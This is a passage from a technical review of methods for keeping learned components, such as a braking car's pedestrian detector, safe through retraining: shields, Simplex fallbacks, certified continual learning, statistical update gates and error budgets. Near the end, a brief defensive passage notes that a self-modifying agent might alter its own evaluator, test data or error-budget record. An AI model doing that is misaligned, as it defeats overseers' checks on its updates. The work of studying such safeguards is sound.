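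The closest examples of the proposal so far are small physical systems. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) presents RoVer-CoRe, which replaces the camera with a fixed limit on the perception error and verifies the controller for every error within that limit. This verification resembles the correctness half of a perception contract, but someone still has to show that the real error stays within the limit.

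*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) replaces the camera with a learned model, which takes the vehicle's state and some random variables and generates observations that the controller might receive. The verifier divides the possible starting states into cells and simulates many journeys from each to look for failures. It also calculates bounds on all the observations the model can generate, the resulting actions and the next states. A proof based on these bounds applies to the real camera only if the model can also generate the observations that the camera would produce.

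*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is a research agenda that goes further. It proposes agents that keep improving their world model as they act, while building a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse. Both E and the component would then change through learning, so a proof based on an earlier version of the world model would need rechecking even if the component had not changed. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, and that its errors can persist through updates.

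## Can a property be guaranteed while the component learns?

Contracts make a component easier to recheck after an update, but the company still finds out only afterwards whether the new version satisfies them. It would be better if learning could not break the property at all. Engineers can try to achieve this by restricting what the component's outputs can cause or what values its parameters can take. Alternatively, they can penalise violations during training, which makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, or reuse the previous proof to recheck each new version faster.

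### Blocking unsafe actions with a shield

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces a learned component's action when the action would break a stated rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. The engineer must supply a safety property in temporal logic and a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.

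Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning program opens and closes the inlet valve, trying to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. In temporal logic, the wear rule for closing the valve is

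□ ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

where X means "one second later" and ∧ means "and". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also stay closed for the two seconds after that.

A program then computes the shield in three steps:

1. It combines the rules and the model of the tank into a game with 602 states. In each turn, the surroundings choose any water level that the model allows, and the controller opens or closes the valve.
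2. It finds the winning region, which contains every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the surroundings do. To find it, the program starts with all the states that break no rule, removes those from which the surroundings can force a violation, and repeats this until nothing changes.
3. In operation, the shield allows an action only if the action is certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

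The finished shield blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, the three compulsory seconds could add 6 litres and fill the tank to 100. The shield also keeps a nearly empty tank filling until it holds 4 litres, because closing the valve at 3 litres for the compulsory three seconds could let the tank run dry. A check of only the current water level would detect the problem too late.

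The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. With replacement, the learner may never stop choosing unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if the model allows a violation to follow.

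The proof uses the rules and the model but not the learner's parameters, so it holds whether the learner is untrained, has forgotten everything, or changes its parameters every second. This is the strongest guarantee available for online learning, and it does not depend on the size of the network.

The guarantee holds only in surroundings that match the model. If the valve sticks and lets in 3 litres a second, the tank can overflow even with the shield running. The game therefore counts every departure from the model as a win for the controller. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) loosens this requirement by defining shields that must work for every model in a stated set, but one of those models still has to match the real surroundings.

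The rules a shield enforces can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, point out that one Singapore driving handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, while another prohibits crossing a double white line. If someone parks badly on a narrow road with such a line, a car can't pass without breaking one of the rules. A shield that enforced both would leave the car waiting behind the parked vehicle indefinitely. Some shields can also reach states in which they allow no action, which *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls "stuck" states.

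### When the learned component is the sensor

The water tank's shield uses a reliable gauge. A shield for the braking car would need the distance to the nearest pedestrian, which the learned detector supplies. If the detector misses a child, the shield will not stop the car.

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a plane that lands by camera. The rule sets a minimum distance between the plane and vehicles on the ground, but a monitor has only the vehicles' apparent positions, so in general it can't evaluate the rule exactly. The paper's monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps and raises an alarm when the estimate passes a threshold. It uses a model, learned from simulated runs, that gives each probability of moving from one state to another as an interval. The monitor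 assumes the worst values in these intervals, so it tends to overestimate the risk. This is safer than underestimating it but causes more false alarms.

Shields can use similar models of perception error. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) explains that the guarantee is then meaningful only if the model is accurate, and that conditions in service never exactly match the data used to build the model. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* does not need a precise model of perception, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. In the paper's case study, agents with imperfect perception reached unsafe states less often with this shield than with shields that assumed perfect perception.

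This weakens the main advantage of shields for a component like the braking camera. A shield built on measured perception errors relies on statistics from one version of the detector. Retraining changes the errors, so the company would have to measure them again and recompute the shield. The guarantee still holds after any change to a learned planner, but not after a change to the detector that the shield relies on. A shield that used radar instead would not depend on the detector, but it would brake for many objects that are not people.

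### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture also leaves the learned component unverified. Zheng and colleagues recommend it as the layer that keeps a system safe during operation. A learned controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when a runtime monitor detects danger. Engineers must specify the safety property, the condition for switching and the behaviour of the simple controller.

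The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still succeed. Suppose a learned planner drives the car at 15 m/s, and the simple controller only brakes. With the half-second delay and braking rate used earlier, the car needs 26.25 metres to stop, plus the one-metre margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers another 1.5 metres before the next check. The monitor must switch as soon as the pedestrian is less than 28.75 metres away, and sooner if the planner might accelerate. A slower monitor or a weaker brake increases this distance, so the simple controller takes over more often.

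Like a shield, this arrangement works for any parameters, provided that the distance is right and the car brakes as the model predicts. The fallback must also work well with the rest of the vehicle. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose safety system braked hard when the car strayed from its planned path and came too close to an obstacle. Another part of the software protected the steering by limiting how quickly the wheels could change angle at low speed. In a tight turn towards a concrete barrier, this limit made the car stray from its path, so the safety system braked. Braking slowed the car, which tightened the steering limit further, and the car could stutter in the middle of an intersection. Each function was simple by itself, and the cause was an unfortunate choice of parameters.

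In the 2000s, NASA tested a learning controller with bounded outputs on a modified F-15. A neural network changed its own parameters in flight to help the pilot keep control after damage. The network added corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. Software monitored these corrections and limited how far and how fast they could move, and the aircraft could return to its conventional controls. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported the results in 2007, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*. Pilots flew in formation while the aircraft simulated a frozen stabilator, one of the movable surfaces at the tail. With the network adapting, the aircraft's pitch response generally improved, but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it.

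Nobody had specified the right correction for each kind of damage, because the network was meant to find it in flight. The limits reduced the harm a bad correction could do, but they could not ensure that a correction within them would make the aircraft easier to fly.

### Keeping the parameters in a safe set

Guaranteeing a property of the component itself requires restricting its parameters. In the two-weight example, the largest output is |w₁| + |w₂|. Retraining changed the weights to (0.6, 0.5), which raised this sum to 1.1, above the limit of 1.

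The training program can keep the output from exceeding 1 by checking |w₁| + |w₂| after every update and, if the sum exceeds 1, dividing both weights by it. Dividing (0.6, 0.5) by 1.1 gives about (0.545, 0.455), and the largest output is then exactly 1. Every later version satisfies the property, whatever data arrive, so nobody has to prove it again.

However, the model can never fit the measurement of 1.1. It outputs 1, leaving an error of 0.1 no matter how often that measurement arrives. If the limit is out of date, the method prevents the model from correcting this error. The method also does little to prevent forgetting, since the weights (0, 0) satisfy the property even though a component with those weights has lost everything it learned.

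For some models, every allowed parameter setting satisfies the property without any correction. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves this for a type of layer whose output is monotone whenever its parameters meet two simple conditions. If the layer's design enforces those conditions, training cannot break monotonicity. This approach works only for properties that match the layer's mathematics, and no known layer guarantees, for example, that pedestrians will be detected.

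For most networks, the set of safe parameters has no simple formula. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for a box inside it, made up of one interval for each parameter. For the two-weight component, a suitable box would be

−0.55 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.55 and −0.45 ≤ w₂ ≤ 0.45

because |w₁| + |w₂| is at most 1 throughout. The update to (0.6, 0.5) lies outside, so the program moves each weight to the nearest end of its interval, which gives (0.55, 0.45). The box also excludes some safe weights, such as (0.7, 0.2), so it prevents some harmless updates.

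In their experiments, the requirement is a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Their program calculates bounds on the network's outputs for each held-out example from that task, covering all the parameter settings in the box. It then enlarges the box as far as it can while keeping the guaranteed accuracy at or above the minimum. Calculating the bounds takes at most four times as long as running the network normally. The company can then use any data and any training method, as long as it clamps the resulting parameters into the box.

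The guarantee covers average accuracy on data like the held-out examples, and it is statistical because the number of examples is finite. With 10,000 independent examples, the guarantee's formula requires a margin of about 1.5 percentage points for 99% confidence. A detector could keep its average accuracy and still stop detecting one rare kind of pedestrian.

A box can be safe and still leave too little room to learn. In one test, a small network had to learn new handwritten digits while the box protected its accuracy on earlier ones:

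| How the program chose the box | Average accuracy on the new digits |
|---|---|
| Largest box it could find | 20% |
| The 5% of weights most important to the old digits frozen | 39% |
| 82.5% of weights frozen, using samples of the new digits to choose them | 73% |

The results varied widely between runs, but the differences were large. The method worked best when the researchers already had examples of the next task. A carmaker that plans to add snowy roads next year could supply such examples, but it could not do so for conditions it doesn't foresee.

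Depth is another limit, because the calculated bounds get looser with each layer, so the early layers of a deep network become effectively frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues restricted the later updates to a final linear layer in their tests with larger image and text models. If a pedestrian detector's early layers cannot represent people in a dust storm, retraining only the last layer may not help.

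### Carrying a certificate through retraining

*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) describes a method for preserving properties that a verifier has already proved, such as property 3 of ACAS Xu or local robustness at a given image. The method stores each proof with a certificate that gives a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. If the neurons of one layer are within their bounds, those of the next layer must be too, and the bounds on the last layer imply the property. A program can check each step separately, which is much faster than repeating the whole proof.

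Retraining then uses the certificates in several ways. The program adds a few artificial examples from the input set of each property, labelled by the old network. It penalises neuron values that leave their bounds. After training, it checks the certificates and runs the verifier again for any that have failed. If the verifier can't prove the property either, the program relaxes some bounds where the property allows it and adjusts the parameters of the affected neurons. The table compares this with ordinary retraining when none of the original training data is available:

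| Network | Neurons | Properties kept, ordinary | Properties kept, certified | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (42 networks) | 310 each | 37 of 42 | 42 of 42 | 89.3% | 89.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 864–944 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 46.9% | 74.7% |
| Small photographs | 3,827–4,582 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 37.0% | 33.0% |
| Income prediction | 139 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 81.9% | 82.6% |

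The artificial examples alone preserved every property except one of the 42 for ACAS Xu. Only one network needed its parameters adjusted after training, which lowered its accuracy from 86.2% to 85.2%. The extra training time was small, about half a minute on top of seven and a half minutes for the photographs.

The certified method's lower accuracy is clearer when some old training data is available. With 20% of that data, ordinary retraining reached 46.8% accuracy on the photographs but kept only 4 of the 25 properties, while the certified method reached 39.8% and kept all 25.

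A network can keep all its certificates while forgetting much of what it has learned. Pham and Sun also taught a network the ten digits in five pairs, starting with 0 and 1, without access to data from earlier pairs. After four rounds of retraining, all 25 robustness properties, which covered images of 0 and 1, still held. The network still recognised those two digits fairly well and had just learned 8 and 9, but it misclassified every image of the digits 2 to 7. Similarly, a braking camera certified only on daytime images could keep all its certificates while forgetting what it had later learned about rain.

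The method guarantees that any certificate remaining at the end is valid, but not that every property will survive. If the new data contradicts a property, the program may fail to restore the certificate, and the company then has to train a new network from scratch. The method also needs a verifier that can handle the network, and the networks here are far smaller than the detectors in cars.

### Turning a rule into a training penalty

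Differentiable logics translate a logical rule into a number that training can improve in small steps. The rule becomes part of the training objective, so engineers can use this method with networks that are too large to verify. Flinkow calls differentiable logics a promising direction for verifying systems that learn, but adds that current versions are limited in what they can express. Safety may require statements about probabilities or about behaviour over time.

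Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, use a simple translation. Each rule becomes a number c that is negative exactly when the network breaks the rule:

| Rule | Value of c |
|---|---|
| a ≥ b | a − b |
| A and B | the smaller of c(A) and c(B) |
| A or B | the larger of c(A) and c(B) |

The training program then adds the penalty max(0, −c) to its usual measure of error. For ACAS Xu, one rule is that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score, which is the highest. At least one of the other four advisories must therefore score as high or higher, so the rule is a series of comparisons joined by "or", and

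c = (highest score among the other four) − (score for "clear of conflict")

If "clear of conflict" has the worst score, 3, and the next worst is 2.5, then c is −0.5 and the penalty is 0.5. Training can reduce the penalty by lowering the first score or raising the second. Once c reaches zero, there is no penalty.

A penalty of zero does not prove that a rule holds for every input, because the training program calculates the penalty only for the inputs it tries. In the two-weight component, the rule f ≤ 1 gives the penalty max(0, f − 1). The unsafe weights (0.6, 0.5) break the rule only when both inputs are close to 1, in a corner that makes up about 0.4% of the input range. If the program tries 100 random inputs, it misses this corner about two times in three and reports a total penalty of zero.

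The penalty also has to compete with the data. Suppose the program does try x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the measurement is 1.1, and minimises

(1.1 − f)² + μ · max(0, f − 1)

where μ sets the weight of the penalty. With μ = 0.1, the minimum is at f = 1.05, so training settles on a violation. With μ = 0.2 or more, the minimum moves to f = 1. Nobody knows the right weight in advance for a large network with many rules, and too much weight on one rule can reduce accuracy elsewhere.

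Bauer-Marquart and colleagues therefore use the penalty only as part of a loop. An optimisation program searches for inputs with negative c, and the training program retrains the network with penalties on those inputs. When the search finds no more, a verifier checks the network, and any new counterexample restarts the loop. Most of the computation is fast and approximate, and the verifier usually has to run only once. The proof covers only the final version of the network, so a component that keeps learning must be verified again after its next update.

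The method is also limited by the quality of the rule. For the braking camera, a company could penalise low confidence whenever a labelled image shows a pedestrian within 27.5 metres. The rule then depends on the labels, so the penalty would not apply to a child whom the annotators missed.

### Reusing the previous proof

With incremental verification, an update may break the property, and the aim is to find out quickly. The simplest form uses the slack in the old proof. The two-weight component's original largest output was 0.9, which is 0.1 below the limit. Any update that changes the two weights by a total of at most 0.1 is therefore safe. This covers the change to (0.55, 0.4) without a new proof, but not the change to (0.6, 0.5).

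Slack can also allow for new inputs. If x₁ and x₂ can rise to 1.1, the original output rises by at most 0.9 × 0.1, to 0.99, and the property still holds. Cheng and Yan look for conditions of this kind for driving networks.

A larger update requires a new search, which can still reuse the structure of the old one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* presents IVAN, a tool that saves the tree of cases into which the verifier split the problem. For the updated network, IVAN starts from the saved cases, leaves out splits that helped little, and tries the most helpful ones first. In a small worked example, a search from scratch needs nine calculations and IVAN needs three.

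IVAN is as reliable as a full verification, and it can still find that the network violates the property. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as a new search on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. In the best case, it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold gain. On easy problems it saved little time or took slightly longer, which matters less because they are quick to verify anyway. The tested networks had 300 to 9,508 neurons.

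These speed-ups come from a mild kind of update. The researchers rounded the weights to 16 or 8 bits, as companies do to make networks run faster, and did not retrain them on new data. They also tested IVAN on five image classifiers after changing every weight at random:

| Size of the change to each weight | Speed compared with a new search |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast |
| 5% | 0.57 to 1.57 times as fast |
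| 10% | 0.57 to 1.05 times as fast |

When the change was 10%, four of the five networks took longer with IVAN than without it, because the old cases no longer suited the new network. Even the 2% change is larger overall than typical fine-tuning, according to the paper, so routine small updates may do better. A company could also run the search with and without IVAN at the same time and stop when either finishes.

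Incremental verification also needs the old and new networks to have the same structure (*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, 2025), so it does not apply when retraining adds neurons. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that old proofs carry over better when a network's weights are rounded than when some of its connections are removed (pruning).

Other methods reuse work across several questions about one version of a network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of node states already ruled out, which speeds up verification by a factor of up to 1.9. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) found that proof sharing, which reuses intermediate results, is sometimes very unlikely to save any time. The paper's improved method was on average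 1.13 times as fast as an earlier one.

Savings of this size can make frequent rechecks easier, but a verifier that handles a few thousand neurons still cannot check a detector with millions of parameters. A recheck also covers only the property that the company proved before. If that property was local robustness around last year's photographs, a successful recheck gives no information about the snowy streets that prompted the update.

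## How can each update be tested before it is accepted?

A company can still test a pedestrian detector that is too large to verify, and a test needs a less complete specification than a proof does. Even if the company cannot specify everything the detector must do, it may be able to specify which updates are acceptable. For example, it can require that a new version miss no more pedestrians and cause no more needless braking than the version in service.

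An update gate is the test that a changed model must pass before it replaces the one in service. The gate in the Navy prototype that Goodman and colleagues built includes performance standards and optional human approval. It also requires either that the current parameters fail the standards, or that the new ones perform better and the operator has told the system to maximise performance. By default, the system therefore keeps a model that meets the standards, which is sensible because every replacement could introduce a mistake.

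Comparing two versions avoids part of the grounding problem. People still have to label the test images, but they don't need a definition of "pedestrian" that covers every possible image. But the new version can keep the old one's faults. If the detector in service misses most wheelchair users, a new version that misses just as many passes the comparison, so a gate also needs some absolute minimums.

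### A constraint with a stated error rate

A test on a finite sample can give the wrong answer, so the gate also needs a limit on how often it may do so. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build this limit into the training algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies constraints of the form

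Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when a model behaves unacceptably. The user chooses g and δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns such a model. The user must be able to recognise a bad outcome but doesn't need to know how often each model would cause one.

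A common way to build such an algorithm has four steps:

1. The user states the constraint. For the braking camera, g could be the probability that the detector reports a pedestrian too late during an approach, minus 1%, with δ = 0.05.
2. A program splits the data into two parts and trains a candidate on one of them.
3. On the other part, it calculates an upper bound on g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
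4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the company keeps the old version.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) credits the "no solution found" output to papers by Thomas and others from 2015 and 2019. This output makes the guarantee possible, because an algorithm that must always return a new model will sometimes have only bad ones to choose from.

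Suppose the candidate detects the pedestrian too late in 10 of 2,000 held-out approaches, or 0.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded measurement, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n), where n is the number of approaches. This margin is 2.7 percentage points, which raises the upper bound to 3.2%, so the candidate fails. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives an upper bound of about 0.85%, so the same candidate passes. Both bounds are valid, but the exact one makes better use of the data. The test can therefore return "No solution found" for a good candidate because the evidence is too weak.

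Thomas and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using it to adjust the rule for calculating insulin doses. A new rule must not make dangerously low blood sugar more common than it is under the current rule. A standard algorithm often proposed rules that broke this constraint, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with three to six months of data.

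### How repeated updates defeat a simple gate

A gate that works well for one update can fail over a long series. Suppose every proposed update is harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one of 50 gets through is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

Losses can also accumulate without any errors in the tests. Gates often allow a small loss, because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal. If each update may lower the pedestrian detection rate by half a percentage point, 20 updates can lower it by 10 points, even though each one met the rule.

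Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep, which occurs when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether it could happen to diagnostic software. The study followed a US Food and Drug Administration proposal to let manufacturers agree in advance on a procedure for future changes.

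They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. They simulated several approval policies:

- Blind approves every update.
- Reset tests each update against the version approved most recently.
- Baseline tests each update against the original version.
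- BAC, short for "bad approval count", tests each update against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- Fixed keeps the original version forever.

They ran each simulation 50 times. The table shows the average sensitivity of the last approved version in three of them:

| Policy | Proposals slowly get worse | Proposals improve, then alternately worsen and improve | Proposals train on more and more data |
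|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between proposals. The rule allows each step, but two consecutive steps make both measures worse. Reset approved about nine updates, and both measures fell by roughly seven points.

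Baseline prevented this decline but did badly in the second simulation, where the proposed updates soon became much better than the original. Later versions could then get a lot worse and still pass. Baseline approved about 42 updates, including many bad ones.

BAC did well in all three simulations, but in the third it took longer to approve improvements than the other policies that allowed updates. Although the final versions were almost equally good under all of these policies, sensitivity averaged over the whole period was 82.5% under BAC and 92.2% under Blind. If a manufacturer's updates are nearly always good, testing each one strictly therefore gives patients worse software for a while.

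### Controlling errors over the whole series

The choice of reference version limits how far performance can fall. Let m be a performance measure, such as the share of pedestrians detected, and ε the allowed loss. If every new version must satisfy

m(new) ≥ m(original) − ε

then the total loss is at most ε after any number of updates, apart from errors in the tests. To protect later improvements as well, the gate can require the same of every version approved so far, as BAC does. If the detector has improved from 90% to 95% and ε is half a point, the next version must reach 94.5%, not just 89.5%.

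An error budget deals with lucky passes. The company chooses a total probability α of ever accepting a harmful update, and divides it among the tests. One suitable rule gives the i-th update the share

αᵢ = α ÷ (i(i + 1))

With α = 0.05, the first three shares are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. Because 1/(i(i + 1)) equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1), nearly all the terms cancel when the shares are added, and the first n shares sum to α(1 − 1/(n + 1)), which approaches α but never exceeds it. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so for 50 harmful updates it is now at most 4.9% instead of 92%.

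*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proves this bound for updates that depend on the results of earlier tests, as when engineers learn from a rejection. The bound requires each test to be valid given everything that happened before it. The company therefore has to freeze the candidate and the test rule, and reserve the test's share of the budget, before it draws the test data. Failed tests also use up their shares, because otherwise the company could submit slight variations of a bad detector until one passed by chance.

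Engineers also like to look at results as they arrive and stop once the new version seems better. This invalidates an ordinary test at the 5% level, because every look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold, and with unlimited looks it eventually will. Wu and colleagues describe a test that remains valid however often anyone checks it. It works like a series of bets:

1. A program starts with a stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of it, say 20%, that the new version will beat the old one on the next test example.
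2. If only the new version is right, the stake grows by a factor of 1.2. If only the old version is right, it shrinks by a factor of 0.8. Otherwise it stays the same.
3. The gate accepts the new version as soon as the stake reaches 1/α.

If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets are fair at best, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the stake must reach 20, which takes at least 17 wins. For the tenth update's share, the stake must reach 2,200, which takes at least 43 wins.

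Feng and colleagues avoid ever smaller shares by limiting errors within a moving window, which was 15 time steps in their simulations. When a test is old enough to leave the window, its share becomes available again. A variant of BAC also adds to the budget whenever a version proves clearly better. These policies can keep approving updates indefinitely, but they don't limit the probability of a bad approval over the product's whole life. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

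### How much testing this takes

Suppose the company wants to show that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches to a pedestrian. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this down to α, the company needs about

n = ln(1/α) ÷ p

failure-free trials. The last column below gives the chance that a detector ten times better than required, with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, gets through them without a failure:

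| Test | Allowed error | Failure-free trials needed | Chance that the better detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with the whole budget | 0.05 | 30,000 | 74% |
| First update | 0.025 | 37,000 | 69% |
| Tenth update | 0.00045 | 77,000 | 46% |
| Fiftieth update | 0.00002 | 108,000 | 34% |

The number of trials required grows slowly, even though the fiftieth share is more than a thousand times smaller than the first. But good detectors fail the stricter tests more often. The company can reduce these rejections by collecting more data and allowing some failures. For a single test at 0.05, allowing one failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000, and the better detector then passes 92% of the time.

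Each trial is a whole approach, because successive frames are too similar to count as independent. Even separate approaches may not be independent, for instance if many come from the same school crossing.

Small improvements are especially hard to confirm. Wu and colleagues considered a new version that beats the old one in 55% of comparisons and loses in 45%, with at most 512 comparisons per test. Their betting test accepted the new version 28.7% of the time at an error level of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth update's share of the allowed error. They calculated that no test could accept it more than 14.6% of the time under those conditions, so even a better test would still usually miss the improvement.

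According to Picardi and colleagues, retraining can invalidate a component's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough for its use, and current practice would then require a complete new assessment. They propose "transfer assurance", in which engineers reassess only the parts of the argument that the change affects. The idea comes from transfer learning, where engineers keep most layers of a network fixed and retrain the rest. Their 2023 paper describes the process but does not settle how to tell reliably which parts of the argument an update affects.

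### Separate estimates for separate situations

A detector can pass a test on average while failing in one kind of weather. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating conditions into situations, such as "rainy night", and estimate the failure probability in each. With r successes and s failures in a situation, their estimate of the success probability is

(r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

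This formula starts at 50% when there are no data and moves towards the observed rate as evidence accumulates. A separate uncertainty score, 2 ÷ (r + s + 2), shows how much the estimate still depends on the starting value. If the system cannot tell for certain which situation it is in, it divides the evidence between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% probability that it was raining when a failure occurred, the failure counts as 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather.

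They applied the method to YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on a large set of street images:

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated success | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

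The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people appear in foggy images at dawn or dusk. If those cases are independent, a standard 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%. The detector is therefore very probably worse in these conditions, but 22 cases are too few to tell how much worse. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, describes the same masking effect in tests of revised requirements.

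A gate could apply a minimum to each situation, but rare situations then determine how much data the company needs. If foggy scenes remained as rare as in this dataset, the company would have to label about 34 million people to get 30,000 in fog at dawn or dusk. It could instead send test cars out on foggy mornings or exclude fog from the operating conditions. Adding conditions makes the problem worse, because ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 combinations.

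CUBICS estimates performance but does not determine whether to accept an update. It also gives old and new observations equal weight, so Herd and colleagues warn that it can become overconfident when performance changes over time. A company that used it to accept or reject updates would have to restart the counts for each new version or justify carrying over some of the old evidence. The method also treats all misses as equally serious, although missing a child five metres away is much worse than missing a distant figure behind a tree.

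### Statistical certificates for self-modifying agents

Some AI agents now propose changes to themselves, so reliable checks matter more, because nobody may examine each change. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical solution in 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to obtain for learning systems, so the Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) applies a similar rule to the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. The agent adopts a change only if validation provides enough evidence that it increases expected reward.

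Wu and colleagues tried their gate on an image classifier with 100 classes. In each of two rounds, a program trained three new versions with different settings and submitted the most promising one. The gate compared it with the current version on 25,000 randomly drawn images:

| Round | Only the new version right | Only the old version right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,941 | 954 | Accept |
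| 2 | 401 | 405 | Keep the old version |

The second candidate scored 0.4 points better on the data used to select it, but the advantage disappeared in the gate's test. On another 12,804 images, it was only 0.04 points better than the version it would have replaced, so rejecting it made almost no difference to performance. Two rounds are too few to measure the gate's error rate.

Simulations gave mixed results for the error budget. In a numerical task, 76.5% of the runs without a confirmation test adopted at least one useless or harmful change. None of the 2,000 runs with the full gate did, but the gate needed almost nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also made no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations than the full gate. In a different set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly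 all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect, and it also blocked useful changes. When improvements were small, the gate accepted about 0.3 of them per run, compared with 1.3 for the ordinary test.

Sengupta's Self-Evolving Agents combines a similar gate with other methods for improving software agents. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the improvement. It then subtracts an allowance for how much the change itself alters the data used to judge the agent. In a trial on 52 programming tasks, the gate accepted no changes. It also took about 90 minutes per round, compared with 7 for the other methods combined, so Sengupta left it out of the main experiments.

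That trial also shows why such gates need a lot of data. Since the gate accepted nothing, the agent ran in the same configuration as the control, yet it solved 36 tasks and the control solved 29. Chance alone therefore produced a difference of seven tasks, more than the five-task gain Sengupta reports for the full system. Each configuration ran only once, so that gain could also be due to chance.

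An agent that can change its own code might also change the test, so Wu and colleagues require that candidates cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. Sengupta points out that the published guarantees behind the gate assume that the agent does not influence the data, and leaves open whether the combined system is safe if the agent does.

### When test data stop matching the road

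All these guarantees apply only to the conditions in which the test data were collected. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier methods against bio-creep can control errors only if the data distribution never changes. For the braking camera, the mix of weather, streets and pedestrians would have to stay the same, but changes in that mix are a main reason for retraining.

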